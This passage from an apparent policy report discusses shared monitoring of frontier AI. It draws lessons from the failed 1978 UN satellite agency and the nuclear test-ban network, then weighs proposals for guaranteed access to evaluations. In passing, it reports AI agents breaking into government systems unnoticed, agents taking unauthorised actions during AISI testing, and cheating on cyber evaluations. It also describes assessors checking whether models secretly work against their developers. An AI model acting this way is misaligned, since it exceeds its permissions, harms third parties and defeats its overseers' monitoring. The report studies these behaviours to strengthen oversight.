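The committee also wanted companies that train frontier models in Australia to give the Australian Signals Directorate early access to new ones, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. This would help Australia only if companies chose to train there. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, questioned whether the country had enough skilled people to carry out the government's plans.

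Britain has more testing experience but doesn't require developers to report incidents. In November, a House of Commons committee listed ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including this one and the lack of legal powers to access models. The committee wants legislation in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from AISI, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

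The government has been less specific. In October, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", and the government said it was considering stronger cyber security legislation. The NCSC and AISI are also studying how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026). Until Britain requires developers to report incidents, AISI could test a company's newest model without learning that one of the company's agents had already entered a British government website.

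## Shared monitoring before AI: the satellite agency proposal and the nuclear test ban

In the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union could photograph each other's missile silos and everyone else's bases from orbit. Most other governments knew only what the superpowers chose to tell them. In 1978 France proposed a UN agency that would eventually own satellites, but it was never created. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 did set up a shared network of sensors, which gives small states the same data as large ones. The network operates even though the treaty has never entered into force.

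### A satellite agency in three phases

George Ignatieff, a Canadian diplomat who sat on the Security Council during the Six-Day War of 1967, complained that its members had to read the New York Times while the superpowers had up-to-date information about the fighting. In *Peacekeeping Satellites*, Dorn (1987) reports this remark and traces the French proposal for a satellite agency through the UN.

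In a memorandum, the French Government (1978) proposed an International Satellite Monitoring Agency that any UN member could join. It would check compliance with disarmament agreements and help to investigate disputes. A state that felt threatened by a neighbour could ask for an investigation, but the agency would need the neighbour's consent. This would have given suspected states a veto that the technology did not require, since a satellite can photograph a country without permission. Under the memorandum, the Security Council could still use its own power to investigate disputes.

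France expected the agency to grow in three phases. A group of government experts worked out the details in the United Nations' *Study on the implications of establishing an international satellite monitoring agency* (1981). The table gives their cost estimates in 1980 prices, as Dorn summarises them, and the last column adds the nearest equivalent in AI evaluation.

| Phase | What the agency would do | Estimated cost | AI equivalent |
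|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interpret images that states with satellites supply | $8 million to set up and $25–30 million a year to run, plus any charge for images | Reading results that a developer passes on |
| 2 | Receive data directly from those states' satellites | $6–8 million per ground station, or $60–80 million for ten | Holding the raw record of every run |
| 3 | Operate its own satellites | About $1 billion for three satellites | Designing and running one's own tests |

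In the first phase, a superpower could hand over the images that suited it and withhold the rest. Ground stations would make this harder, because the agency would receive the data before anyone had sorted it. But the satellite's owner would still decide where to point the camera. The agency could choose what to look at only in the third phase.

Spain made this argument in its reply to the UN, which published the views of 38 governments in *Monitoring of Disarmament Agreements and Strengthening of International Security* (1979). Spain considered the first phase "far from perfect" and wanted the agency to control launching, reception, processing and interpretation, and to have its own launching base.

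The third phase matches AI testing less closely than the first two. An agency with its own satellite could photograph a Soviet base without Moscow's consent, but a state with its own tests still needs someone else to give it access to the model.

The agency would also have needed very sharp images. In a preliminary report, also titled *Monitoring of Disarmament Agreements and Strengthening of International Security* (1979), the UN's experts estimated that detecting large weapon systems would take images showing details three to five metres across. Identifying most types of weapon would take images showing details of about half a metre, which only a few national systems could provide. Satellites could not monitor compliance with some treaties at all, such as the ban on placing nuclear weapons on the seabed.

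### Why the superpowers said no

Most of the governments that replied supported the satellite agency proposal, at least in principle, and only the United States and Cuba opposed it outright. Austria argued that excluding almost every state from observing nuclear forces was a main cause of distrust.

In its reply, the United States raised problems that any shared evaluation body would also face. An agency that needed consensus would be paralysed, while few states would let a majority vote settle questions about their security. If every member saw all the data, some would see sensitive material about treaties they had not joined, but limits on access would be hard to agree on and probably impossible to enforce. Interpreting an image might also require other intelligence the agency would not have.

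The United States then objected to the first and third phases. It argued that in the first phase the agency, with no satellites of its own, would depend on data that individual states had selected, which was also Spain's complaint. In the third phase the agency would have satellites, but the United States warned that it might cost as much as the entire UN budget. The United States also doubted that states would hand over raw data that might reveal how well their satellites worked and help others evade detection.

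The Soviet Union objected that the agency would monitor states without any link to disarmament, and questioned its legal status. Both superpowers abstained when the General Assembly voted for a preliminary study in 1978 and an in-depth one in 1979. In December 1982 the Assembly voted 126 to 9, with 11 abstentions, to ask the Secretary-General how to put the study's institutional conclusions into practice. This time the Soviet Union voted against and the United States abstained, according to Dorn. The Secretary-General replied in 1983 that members would first have to agree on a process and a legal framework, and no government took the matter further.

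Opposition from the main satellite-owning states seems a better explanation for the proposal's failure than cost. Doyle (1998), in *Confidence Building Measures Using Space Resources*, thinks that cost most likely defeated it early on, but also notes that these states had still not agreed to it by the end of 1992. The first phase would have cost perhaps $30 million a year, and the experts put even the most expensive version at well under 1% of world spending on arms. In 1989 France proposed a low-cost agency that would only process images from existing satellites, and that proposal also failed.

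Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA when France made its proposal, later gave a franker account of American motives. He wrote in 1985 that the United States had wanted "exclusive control over the data", which he now thought had been a mistake. Other countries were building satellites anyway, he argued, and the United States could share its older technology without much risk. Even so, the agency he proposed instead would have let the United States withhold images to protect a collection system.

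France had meanwhile been developing its own satellites. In 1981 the head of its space agency, Hubert Curien, described a civilian satellite already in production and a military one to follow, according to *European Satellite Surveillance Urged by France's CNES Head* (1981). Budget cuts delayed the military programme, and France did not launch its first military imaging satellite until 1995, with Italy and Spain as partners.

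The Western European Union, a defence organisation, also set up a centre to interpret satellite images. In 1991 the Union committed about $43 million for the centre's first three years and planned a staff of about 30. Doyle, writing seven years later, called this the only successful international effort of its kind. The centre gave a small group of fairly rich countries what amounted to the first phase of the French plan. Kenya and Bolivia, which had also supported the UN agency, got nothing comparable.

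### How the test-ban network works

Other states could detect nuclear explosions despite the superpowers' refusal, because the explosions shake the ground far beyond the country that sets them off. In 1976 a group of scientists from several countries began designing a shared detection system, twenty years before there was a treaty for it to serve. They ran three worldwide trials of it, starting in 1984, 1991 and 1995. Like these trials, the AI institutes' joint exercises develop common methods before governments have agreed on what to do with the results.

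The treaty bans all nuclear explosions. It cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and the United States and China are among those that have not. Russia ratified it but withdrew its ratification in 2023. Meanwhile, a preparatory organisation in Vienna, usually known as the CTBTO, has been building and running the monitoring network. About nine-tenths of the planned 321 stations and 16 laboratories are in operation.

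Data pass through the system in five steps.

1. Stations record signals. The plan includes 170 seismic stations for waves in the ground, 11 hydroacoustic stations for sound in the oceans, 60 infrasound stations for very low sounds in the air and 80 stations that sample the air for radioactive material.
2. The stations send their data to the International Data Centre in Vienna, with a digital signature that helps reveal tampering. The 50 primary seismic stations transmit continuously, while the 120 auxiliary ones respond to requests from the centre.
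3. Computers match signals from different stations and estimate where and when each event happened. A first automatic list is usually ready within about two hours.
4. Analysts correct the list over the following days. They remove false events, add ones the computers missed and publish a reviewed bulletin.
5. National data centres receive the bulletins. They can also obtain the underlying recordings and analyse them independently.

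Article IV of the treaty gives member states "equal, open, convenient and timely access to all stored data". This includes raw recordings as well as processed results, so Costa Rica is entitled to the same seismogram as the United States. Every member therefore gets the equivalent of the first two phases of the French plan, and part of the third, because any state can add records from its own seismometers.

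The International Data Centre can screen out events that look natural, but the treaty leaves each state to make the final judgement on whether an event was a nuclear test. Members can see recordings without waiting for a committee to vote on what they mean, which avoids the paralysis that the United States had predicted for the satellite agency.

### The North Korean test of February 2013

North Korea has not signed the treaty and hosts none of its stations. When it set off its third nuclear explosion on 12 February 2013, 94 seismic stations and two infrasound stations in the network detected it. Governments received the first automatic estimate of the explosion's time, place and size in little more than an hour, before North Korea announced the test.

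Seismologists can usually tell an explosion from an earthquake by comparing the waves that travel through the Earth's interior with those that travel along its surface. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, whereas an earthquake happens when rocks slide past each other. An explosion therefore tends to produce weaker surface waves than an earthquake whose interior waves are equally strong.

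Estimating the bomb's power was harder. One common formula for hard rock is *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*, where *m* is the seismic magnitude, *Y* is the explosive yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10. The CTBTO measured a magnitude of about 4.9, which gives 4 kilotons. A magnitude of 5.2 would give 10 kilotons, so a small disagreement about magnitude greatly changes the estimated yield. The estimate also depends on the type of rock and the depth of the explosion. South Korea's defence ministry estimated 6 to 7 kilotons, while a German government institute first estimated 40. Both governments could examine the shared recordings, but this did not ensure that their experts would agree.

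Seismic waves also cannot show on their own that an underground explosion was nuclear, since a large enough pile of chemical explosives could produce a similar signal. The network has to detect radioactive gas to show that. In April 2013 a station at Takasaki in Japan, about 1,000 kilometres from the test site, detected two forms of xenon that nuclear fission produces. Half of one decays in about five days and half of the other in about twelve, so their ratio shows roughly how long ago the fission took place. The ratio was consistent with fission more than 50 days earlier, and the test had taken place 55 days before the measurement. The CTBTO announced the finding on 23 April, ten weeks after the explosion.

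American intelligence can be faster than the shared network at this stage. After North Korea's first test, in October 2006, United States aircraft collected air samples within two days, and the government announced within a week that they contained radioactive debris. The shared network's evidence came from a station in northern Canada about two weeks after the test. A state without such aircraft had to trust the American samples or wait for the network's evidence.

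Satellite images can help fill gaps, but Open Nuclear Network's *Strengthening Nuclear Test Ban Monitoring and Verification* warns that much of the activity visible at test sites has several possible explanations that images and other public information cannot rule out.

### Intelligence and inspections

Once the treaty is in force, any member will be able to request an inspection of up to 1,000 square kilometres of another member's territory. It can base the request on the network's data, on information from its own satellites and other technical systems, or on both. Allowing national information mainly favours the great powers, because small states will rarely have secret evidence of their own and will usually have to rely on the network's data.

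A 51-member council would have 96 hours to decide on an inspection request, and at least 30 members would have to vote in favour. Council members could check any seismic evidence against recordings they already held. If the case rested on secret images from the United States, they would depend on how much it was willing to show them, as members of the Security Council did over Iraq in 2003.

In August 1997, American officials suspected that Russia had carried out a nuclear test on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. Seismologists outside the government used recordings shared by several countries to locate the event under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the test site. By November the CIA had accepted that the event was almost certainly not nuclear.

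The network is less useful for checking claims about very small explosions. In 2019 the head of the American Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was "probably" not keeping to a complete ban on tests. The network was designed to detect explosions of about one kiloton. It often detects much smaller ones, but it could miss one of a few kilograms or tonnes, so other states could not refute the claim by showing that its seismometers had recorded no explosion.

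### Hosts, costs and national experts

The stations are spread across about 90 countries. The United States and Russia are responsible for about a fifth of the facilities, and Australia hosts more than 20. A host country can still interrupt the data from its own stations. In August 2019, after a deadly explosion during a Russian weapons test, several Russian stations that monitor radioactivity temporarily stopped sending data to other governments. Russia said that sending it was voluntary. Stations elsewhere kept operating, but those closest to an accident can provide the most valuable measurements.

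Member states share the CTBTO's costs under a scale based on the UN's. Its budget is about $130 million a year, and the United States pays more than a fifth of that despite never having ratified the treaty. The organisation pays to run most types of station, while hosts generally pay to run the auxiliary seismic ones. A poor country therefore gets data from hundreds of stations for a small fraction of their cost. If the United States refused to pay, the network would be weaker, but other states would keep the recordings they already had.

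More than 100 states have set up national data centres, but fewer can reach an independent judgement, since a centre may have only a few staff, who also do other work. The CTBTO provides free software and training, but a government still needs someone who can recognise an odd signal and explain it to ministers. Most states probably rely on the International Data Centre's bulletin and on the views of better-equipped governments. They still benefit, because experts in dozens of countries would check any false claim about a large explosion against the same recordings.

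### What carries over to AI

The test-ban network protects small states mainly because seismic waves cross borders and can be detected without the testing state's consent. North Korea refused to sign the treaty, but seismic waves from its nuclear test still reached Japan. A frontier model on a company's servers gives off no comparable signal, so evaluators need the company's consent to test it.

Attacks by AI agents are a partial exception. When an agent breaks into a computer, it leaves traces there as well as in its developer's records. States could pool these traces as they pool seismic recordings, and a pattern across several countries might reveal an agent that no single country had noticed. But a seismometer records a test even when nobody expects one, while an agent can go unnoticed if nobody is looking for it, as nobody was at Australia's portal. Many victims would also be reluctant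 to admit a breach.

Raw earthquake data are also safer to share than raw AI test data. A seismogram is little help to someone trying to build a bomb, whereas the transcript of an AI test can contain instructions for an attack. If an AI body gave every member equal access to its records, poor security in any one member state could therefore expose them all.

The physics of explosions does not change, so recordings from the 1980s can still help scientists interpret new ones. AI tests, however, go out of date, so an AI network would need to spend a larger share of its budget on new tests and on people who can design them.

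The separation of measurement from judgement should be easier to copy. Governments disagree about how much risk from AI is acceptable, just as they disagree about Russia and North Korea. A joint body could report that a model completed an attack in 12 of 12 attempts, describe the conditions and release whatever records were safe to share. Members could then decide for themselves whether the model was safe. Recent proposals for AI treaties would have to specify who does the measuring.

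The network also shows that states can share data before a treaty is in force. But the inspections, which would let outsiders enter another country, can't begin until the treaty takes effect. Similarly, the AI institutes already share tests of open-weight models but not access to unreleased ones.

### Europe builds Galileo

By 2001 Europeans had less reason to worry about GPS than they had a few years earlier. The United States had promised in 1996 to keep civilian use of GPS free worldwide. In May 2000 it stopped deliberately degrading the civilian signal, which had caused position errors of up to about 100 metres.

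European governments nevertheless approved Galileo in March 2002. In December 2001 the American deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, had written to European defence ministers that he was concerned Galileo's signals could interfere with military GPS. President Jacques Chirac of France warned that without such projects Europe would become America's technological "vassal". Without Galileo, European airlines and armed forces would have had no comparable alternative to GPS if Washington had gone back on its assurances.

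In 2004 the United States and the EU compromised, agreeing to make their civilian signals compatible and to keep Galileo's secure signal apart from the American military one, so that American forces could jam Galileo in a war zone without disrupting their own navigation. Europe therefore gained protection against losing GPS but not against local jamming. In 2007 the United States announced that its next generation of satellites would not be able to degrade the civilian signal in the old way. Europe's decision may have encouraged this, since degrading GPS would achieve less once users had an alternative.

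Galileo began its first services in December 2016, more than 14 years after the decision to build it. It broke down for about six days in July 2019, but most users hardly noticed because their devices switched to GPS. Having two systems under separate control protected Europeans from a failure of their own system as well as from an American decision to restrict GPS.

A European frontier model would be harder to sustain. GPS did not become many times better while Europe was catching up, but Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading AI models multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, matching the leaders in three years would cost between 8 and 43 times as much as matching them today.

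Galileo's members also depend on each other. Britain helped pay for and build the system, but when Britain left the EU, it lost access to the secure service for governments and armed forces. It considered building its own system for an estimated £3 billion to £5 billion, but dropped the plan in 2020. British phones still use Galileo's open signal, while British forces rely on the American military signal.

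## Proposals for guaranteed access, and the case against them

Europe built its own alternative to GPS, but non-leading states cannot easily do the same for American models, so analysts have looked for ways to make Washington and American companies promise access and keep that promise. Most of their proposals cover use access. Few cover testing access or evaluation results, though the same enforcement methods could work for all three.

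### Promises, bargaining and shared capacity

Woodward and Rogoyski want non-leading states to negotiate standing assurances like those that protect supplies of energy and weapons. The United States would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies first, exempt them where possible and provide a remedy if it broke these commitments. Consultation alone would have helped in June 2026, when even a week's notice would have let ministries switch to other models. The remedy would be harder to obtain, because governments rarely let outsiders review their decisions on national security. Allies might also have to make concessions in return. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with Washington.

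In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht proposes agreements between governments and developers that would set guarantees for a whole country's ministries and businesses. He separates three risks: a supplier might raise prices, ration service when computing power runs short, or cut a country off. Competition between suppliers deals with the first risk, and spreading data centres across several countries reduces the second. Leicht thinks no affordable arrangement can remove the third.

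Evaluation results carry similar risks, since a developer could send less detailed reports, send them late or send none. But a country can stockpile the results it receives, and although these go out of date, nobody can cut off its access to them. Leicht points out that a country cannot stockpile AI capability, because running a model takes computing power at that moment.

A state with something to trade has a better chance of enforcing a promise. In an interview with Tom Reed (2026), Leicht recommends that allies control things the American AI industry needs, such as advanced manufacturing. Forethought, a research group, goes further and suggests that allies offer data centres, investment and diplomatic support in return for the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. If Washington refused, the allies would threaten to sell chips and chip-making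 equipment to China instead. Forethought concedes that this threat is far outside what governments now consider.

The threat is a poor way to get evaluation results. Washington would not believe that the Netherlands would break up an alliance over a late test report. And while turning to China might give the Dutch access to Chinese models, it would not help them learn what an unreleased American model can do.

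Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) rejects threats of this kind. It notes that American companies depend on European, Japanese and South Korean equipment, but argues that using that dependence as pressure would invite the confrontation that allies want to avoid. It proposes that allies build enough shared capacity, mainly in robotics and critical infrastructure, to keep a choice of suppliers, which would leave them needing fewer promises from any one supplier. It also proposes that they buy from one another to give the new suppliers a market.

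Even this could provoke Washington. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, to the 35 signatories of an American statement on AI. The draft warned that members of Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain group, could not also join "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. It was apparently aimed at a new Chinese-led organisation, but the wording could also cover a shared testing body with no link to China. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

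ECFR wants the EU to start a club of middle powers that would pool research and computing power to develop their own models. Members would pay to use Europe's planned AI computing centres and open their own in return. The club would leave governance until later because countries such as Japan and India care more about innovation. Shared evaluation might therefore have to wait too. Leicht told Reed that a competitive allied model would cost about $500 billion over four years, and that each six months of delay would add about $100 billion. Leicht doubts that governments will fund such a model. Its average cost of $125 billion a year could instead pay for more than 1,000 national evaluation programmes at $100 million each.

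Of these proposals, the one in Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) comes closest to covering evaluation results. It recommends strengthening the existing network of AI institutes so that members can share information about threats and send teams across borders in a crisis. Members would negotiate with developers as a bloc, appealing to the companies' interest in keeping customers' trust and avoiding widespread disruption. This plan could start sooner than the others because the network already exists, but members can share only the information they have, and most have never tested an unreleased frontier model.

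| Proposal | What it would mainly secure | What would enforce it | What it offers on evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing assurances (Woodward and Rogoyski) | Continued use of models | Agreed remedies and contracts | A recommendation that states invest in their own testing |
| Import agreements (Leicht) | Continued use of models | Contracts, rival suppliers and control of scarce inputs | Nothing specific |
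| Bargaining (Forethought) | Use on the same terms as Americans | Threats to withhold chips or turn to China | Disclosure of how the US government's AI should behave |
| Middle-power club (ECFR) | Models that members build themselves | Members' ownership of the models and computers | Nothing at first |
| Coordination (Chatham House) | Shared warnings and help in a crisis | Companies' interest in trust and stability | Exchange through the institutes |
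| Choice of suppliers (Brookings) | Ability to switch | Members' own capacity and purchasing | Testing as one of several shared projects |

### What governments have asked for

On 21 September 2026, leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a statement led by Norway and Finland. The statement asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give qualified evaluators "sufficient access to assess risks". It does not define "qualified" or "sufficient", so a developer could choose a private American evaluator, give it the lowest level of access and claim to have complied.

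The signatories also want countries in all regions to have access to "trusted evaluation". This request is modest, since Kenya, which signed, could have access to a trusted evaluation by reading one of AISI's reports, with no right to the transcripts or the model. The statement sets no deadline or penalty. However, the signatories ask UN members to consider an international institution that could enable verification, and such an institution might eventually set both.

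Leaders from 31 countries attended a follow-up meeting on 28 October, and experts from interested states will study possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*.

Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) notes that Britain did not sign the September statement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham instead told the UN that month that he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek common standards on AI. He said these would provide "the transparency and access we need" to prepare for new models, according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026). Two days later, Politico revealed that the White House had asked companies to withhold models from AISI.

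On 30 November, Burnham set out principles for the agreement, including human control, transparency and independent verification, according to Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, seeks G20 accord* (2026). The proposed "Manchester Compact" would also call for incident reporting, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Independent verification could mean that foreign institutes test American models, or only that American auditors do, so a country that wants access would need the text to specify which.

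The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so either could weaken the text. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), citing Politico, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a very tight timetable. The leaders' summit is in November 2027. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long, yet Britain plans to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the G20 talks stall, Britain could be left without either an international agreement or a dedicated law.

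On 9 November, Britain joined a more specific agreement, signing a declaration in Paris with eight other governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), signatories will publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and create a shared public repository, which could include test protocols and risk assessments. A small state could then compare models without asking each developer for its results.

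But signatories can decide for themselves what is sensitive, and the findings that matter most for security are the most likely to qualify. If a developer published nothing about a model's hacking ability, readers would not know whether it had skipped the test or withheld the result. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed the declaration when BetaKit covered it in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

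President Macron has since suggested a way to enforce the declaration. He told a UN summit in Barbados that companies should have to accept its principles before they can sell in a market, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. If several large economies adopted this condition, they would have more leverage than any one of them would have alone. But a developer could accept principles this vague without giving anyone much access.

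Smaller agreements may produce exchanges sooner. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, ministers committed on 12 November to explore exchanging knowledge of advanced AI's capabilities and risks. Norway could learn unpublished information from AISI, but it gained no right to receive it.

### Assessors inside the laboratories

Private evaluators already have access that most governments lack. ITPro reports that four organisations will each examine a different part of OpenAI's work under agreements the company announced in November.

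| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
| METR | Alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward |
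| Transluce | What OpenAI's own tests of alignment miss |
| Goodfire | How models change during training, to help find and fix faults |

An assessor with access to training data and records of flagged behaviour might notice an intrusion during development, like the one into Australia's Medicare portal. Transluce's task is unusual because it covers the developer's choice of tests as well as the results.

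OpenAI says public reporting is one purpose of the agreements, and the assessors' reports are still to come. Goodfire will publish its findings, although its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. The announced terms do not specify how much OpenAI can remove from a report. They also give foreign governments no role, so they would apparently see only what the public sees. The European Commission could use its legal powers to demand more from OpenAI, but most governments have no such powers.

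OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary American agreement. If OpenAI narrowed the assessors' access, the US government might object, but Canada or Kenya would have no formal grounds to complain. An order like the one in June could also exclude any foreign nationals working for the assessors.

European governments may try to place their own assessors in laboratories. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* reports that Hungary's technology minister, whose government has proposed external evaluators in laboratories, urged the EU on 1 December to initiate an international agreement. An easier step would be to change the private assessors' contracts. If METR found that an agent in training had entered a foreign hospital's network, its contract could allow it to warn that country's cyber security agency directly,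 without handing over any of OpenAI's code. This way, the agency would not have to rely on OpenAI to report the intrusion.

### Objections to sharing results

Detailed results, especially transcripts, can help attackers, and criminals can use even a score to decide which model is worth stealing. Governments can reduce this risk by sharing different parts of a result with different people. AISI published success rates, costs and test conditions for Zero Energy but not a guide to the attack, and a few vetted experts in each country could read the rest. Secrecy also tends to become less necessary once open-weight models catch up, because attackers can then produce similar transcripts themselves. Details of unfixed flaws would have to stay secret for longer.

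A second worry is that every new tester is another place where a model could leak or cause an accident. AISI's own record supports this, because agents in its July test took unauthorised action against real people and projects. On 1 October, AISI published an update on security changes to its evaluations and the work that remained (AI Security Institute, 2026). ITPro has also reported that misconfigurations by Irregular, the private firm that tested Kimi K3, led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

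If each organisation that tests a model independently has a 2% chance of a serious leak or accident in a year, the chance of at least one is about 6% with three testers and 45% with 30. This is a good argument against giving 30 governments a dangerous model, but a weaker one against giving them results, because they could send staff to two or three secure sites and take home only the records they are cleared to hold. They would depend on whoever ran those sites, so at least one site should be outside the United States.

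Guaranteed access could also expose developers' secrets. Full transcripts might help a rival imitate a model, and a government might pass them to a company it wants to support, such as France's Mistral. Yet OpenAI has agreed to show private assessors source code and training data, which are more valuable than most test results. OpenAI can sue a private assessor that leaks, but suing a foreign state is harder. Governments could address this concern by giving access only to named evaluators, barring them from working for AI companies for a period, and keeping the material away from ministries that fund domestic developers.

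Washington made its September request because it wanted American systems to be secure before partners receive new models. A short head start might be acceptable, but it is hard to fit into the present timetable. The 30 days of testing in June's executive order include about 21 working days, barely more than the minimum of 20 that Charnock and colleagues propose. If American agencies had the model to themselves for the first five working days, partners would have only about 16. Partners could have the full 20 if they started at the same time as the agencies, or if the developer released the model after five weeks instead of 30 days. If the head start had a fixed length, allies would also know when a delay had become a refusal.

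The hardest objection to answer is that a guarantee might fail in a crisis, when states need it most. Chatham House warns that even close alignment with a superpower does not ensure access to its best models in an emergency. Leicht compares a complete cutoff to a nuclear option, because it would destroy the exporting country's credibility and badly damage its companies. A government might still cut off access if it believed its security was threatened.

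A guarantee would be more useful in smaller disputes, where the reasons for refusing are weaker. The two interruptions of 2026 arose from disputes like this, and both reportedly ended within weeks. Woodward and Rogoyski expect such measures to recur, because governments tend to reuse a measure once they have shown it works. If a guarantee were broken, the state would still have the results it had already received.

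Finally, knowing what a model can do does not by itself improve security. Britain and New Zealand gave their companies similar advice about Mythos Preview, although only Britain had tested it. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that for a state with little money, improving basic security almost certainly gives more protection today than training a model. It could also give more protection than evaluation, since a better estimate of an attacker's ability will not much help a ministry that leaves known flaws unpatched for months.

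Results can still show where to spend the money. A score on a cyber range gives only a general sense of urgency, but a hospital can use a list of the flaws a model found in widely used software to decide what to patch. Woodward and Rogoyski also note that much defensive work, including reviewing code and deciding which patches to install first, does not need the best models. For the work that does, they recommend schemes that would keep those models available to allied cyber security agencies and emergency teams even when a government restricts access for everyone else. An agreement on results would be more useful if it came with such a scheme.

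### What a credible guarantee would need

The following terms are this report's analysis of what it would take to correct the weaknesses in the cases and proposals so far. No government has proposed them as a package.

The agreement would first have to specify which models it covers. It could replace Washington's classified threshold with a public one based, for example, on computing power and scores on agreed tests. It should also cover models that companies use only internally, such as the one behind the Medicare breach.

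Each deadline should be shorter than the delay it is meant to prevent. Washington could have promised to restore access within 30 days, imposed both of 2026's interruptions and still kept its word. A more useful agreement might require:

- a list of planned tests when government testing begins
- preliminary results ten working days before release
- full records by the release date
- notice of any serious incident within 48 hours of its discovery
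- a written explanation within two working days if a developer withholds anything.

Developers could keep a sensitive finding secret but would still have to list the test and mark the result as withheld. If the Paris repository adopted this rule, readers would no longer confuse a secret result with a test that nobody ran.

States would also need the raw records, including transcripts, settings, failed runs and the exact version of the model, because a summary might hide the kind of cheating that AISI found in its cyber evaluations. These records are more dangerous to share than the test ban's seismic data, so it would be better to give every member only the summary and the list of tests, and let a smaller group of cleared evaluators read everything.

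Keeping copies in several countries would stop any one government from blocking access to the records, but each readable copy adds to the risk of a leak. A cryptographic method called secret sharing can reduce this risk. The developer encrypts the records and splits the key among five countries so that any three together, but no fewer, can open them.

Suppose each country has a 10% chance of being unable or unwilling to help when members need the records, and a 5% chance of leaking whatever it holds. If these chances are independent, the options compare as follows.

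| Arrangement | Chance that members cannot read the records | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| One country holds a readable copy | 10% | 5% |
| Five countries each hold a readable copy | 0.001% | 23% |
| Five countries hold parts of the key, and any three can use them | 0.9% | 0.1% |

The third arrangement does well on both counts, but only if the countries decide independently. Five close American allies might all refuse to open the records after one call from Washington. The group should therefore include states with different relationships to the United States. Chatham House suggests Switzerland, Singapore and Britain as hosts for private diplomatic channels in an AI crisis, and they might suit this role too. The United States would probably object to some of the holders, so members would have to trade some independence for its cooperation. They would also need developers to deposit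 the records early, because the shared key only opens results that have been deposited.

The penalty for refusal must be one that members would impose. A threat to stop exporting chip-making equipment is too extreme to be believable in most disputes. Members could instead agree to stop signing new government contracts with a developer until it supplies what it owes. If new contracts were worth €500 million a year, the developer would lose about €10 million a week. Existing services would continue, so members' hospitals would not be cut off. The suspension should start automatically, because otherwise Washington could press each government separately not to apply it.

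A developer might refuse access because the American government told it to. If the agreement always excused such refusals, companies could ask for an order whenever they wanted to avoid testing, but if it never did, they would have to break one country's rules to satisfy another's. The agreement could instead excuse a developer only if it produced a binding written order. An informal request like September's would not count, so Washington would have to take public responsibility for the refusal. Members could then respond to Washington directly, perhaps by withholding the test findings they normally share with American agencies until access is restored.

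American agencies would miss those findings only if they were valuable, and a country that only receives results has much less to withhold. AISI has found vulnerabilities that developers wanted to fix, and other institutes could contribute tests in their own languages or of their own infrastructure. The United States would also benefit if foreign institutes promptly told it about escaped agents or flaws in software Americans use.

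Non-leading states could adopt some of these terms without American consent. Britain and Norway could turn their plan to explore exchanges into a duty to share findings by a fixed date. But developers may give AISI access to fewer models if they know other governments will see the results. Britain would probably have to start by sharing results from tests of released and open-weight models, then ask developers to accept wider sharing when it renews its agreements with them.
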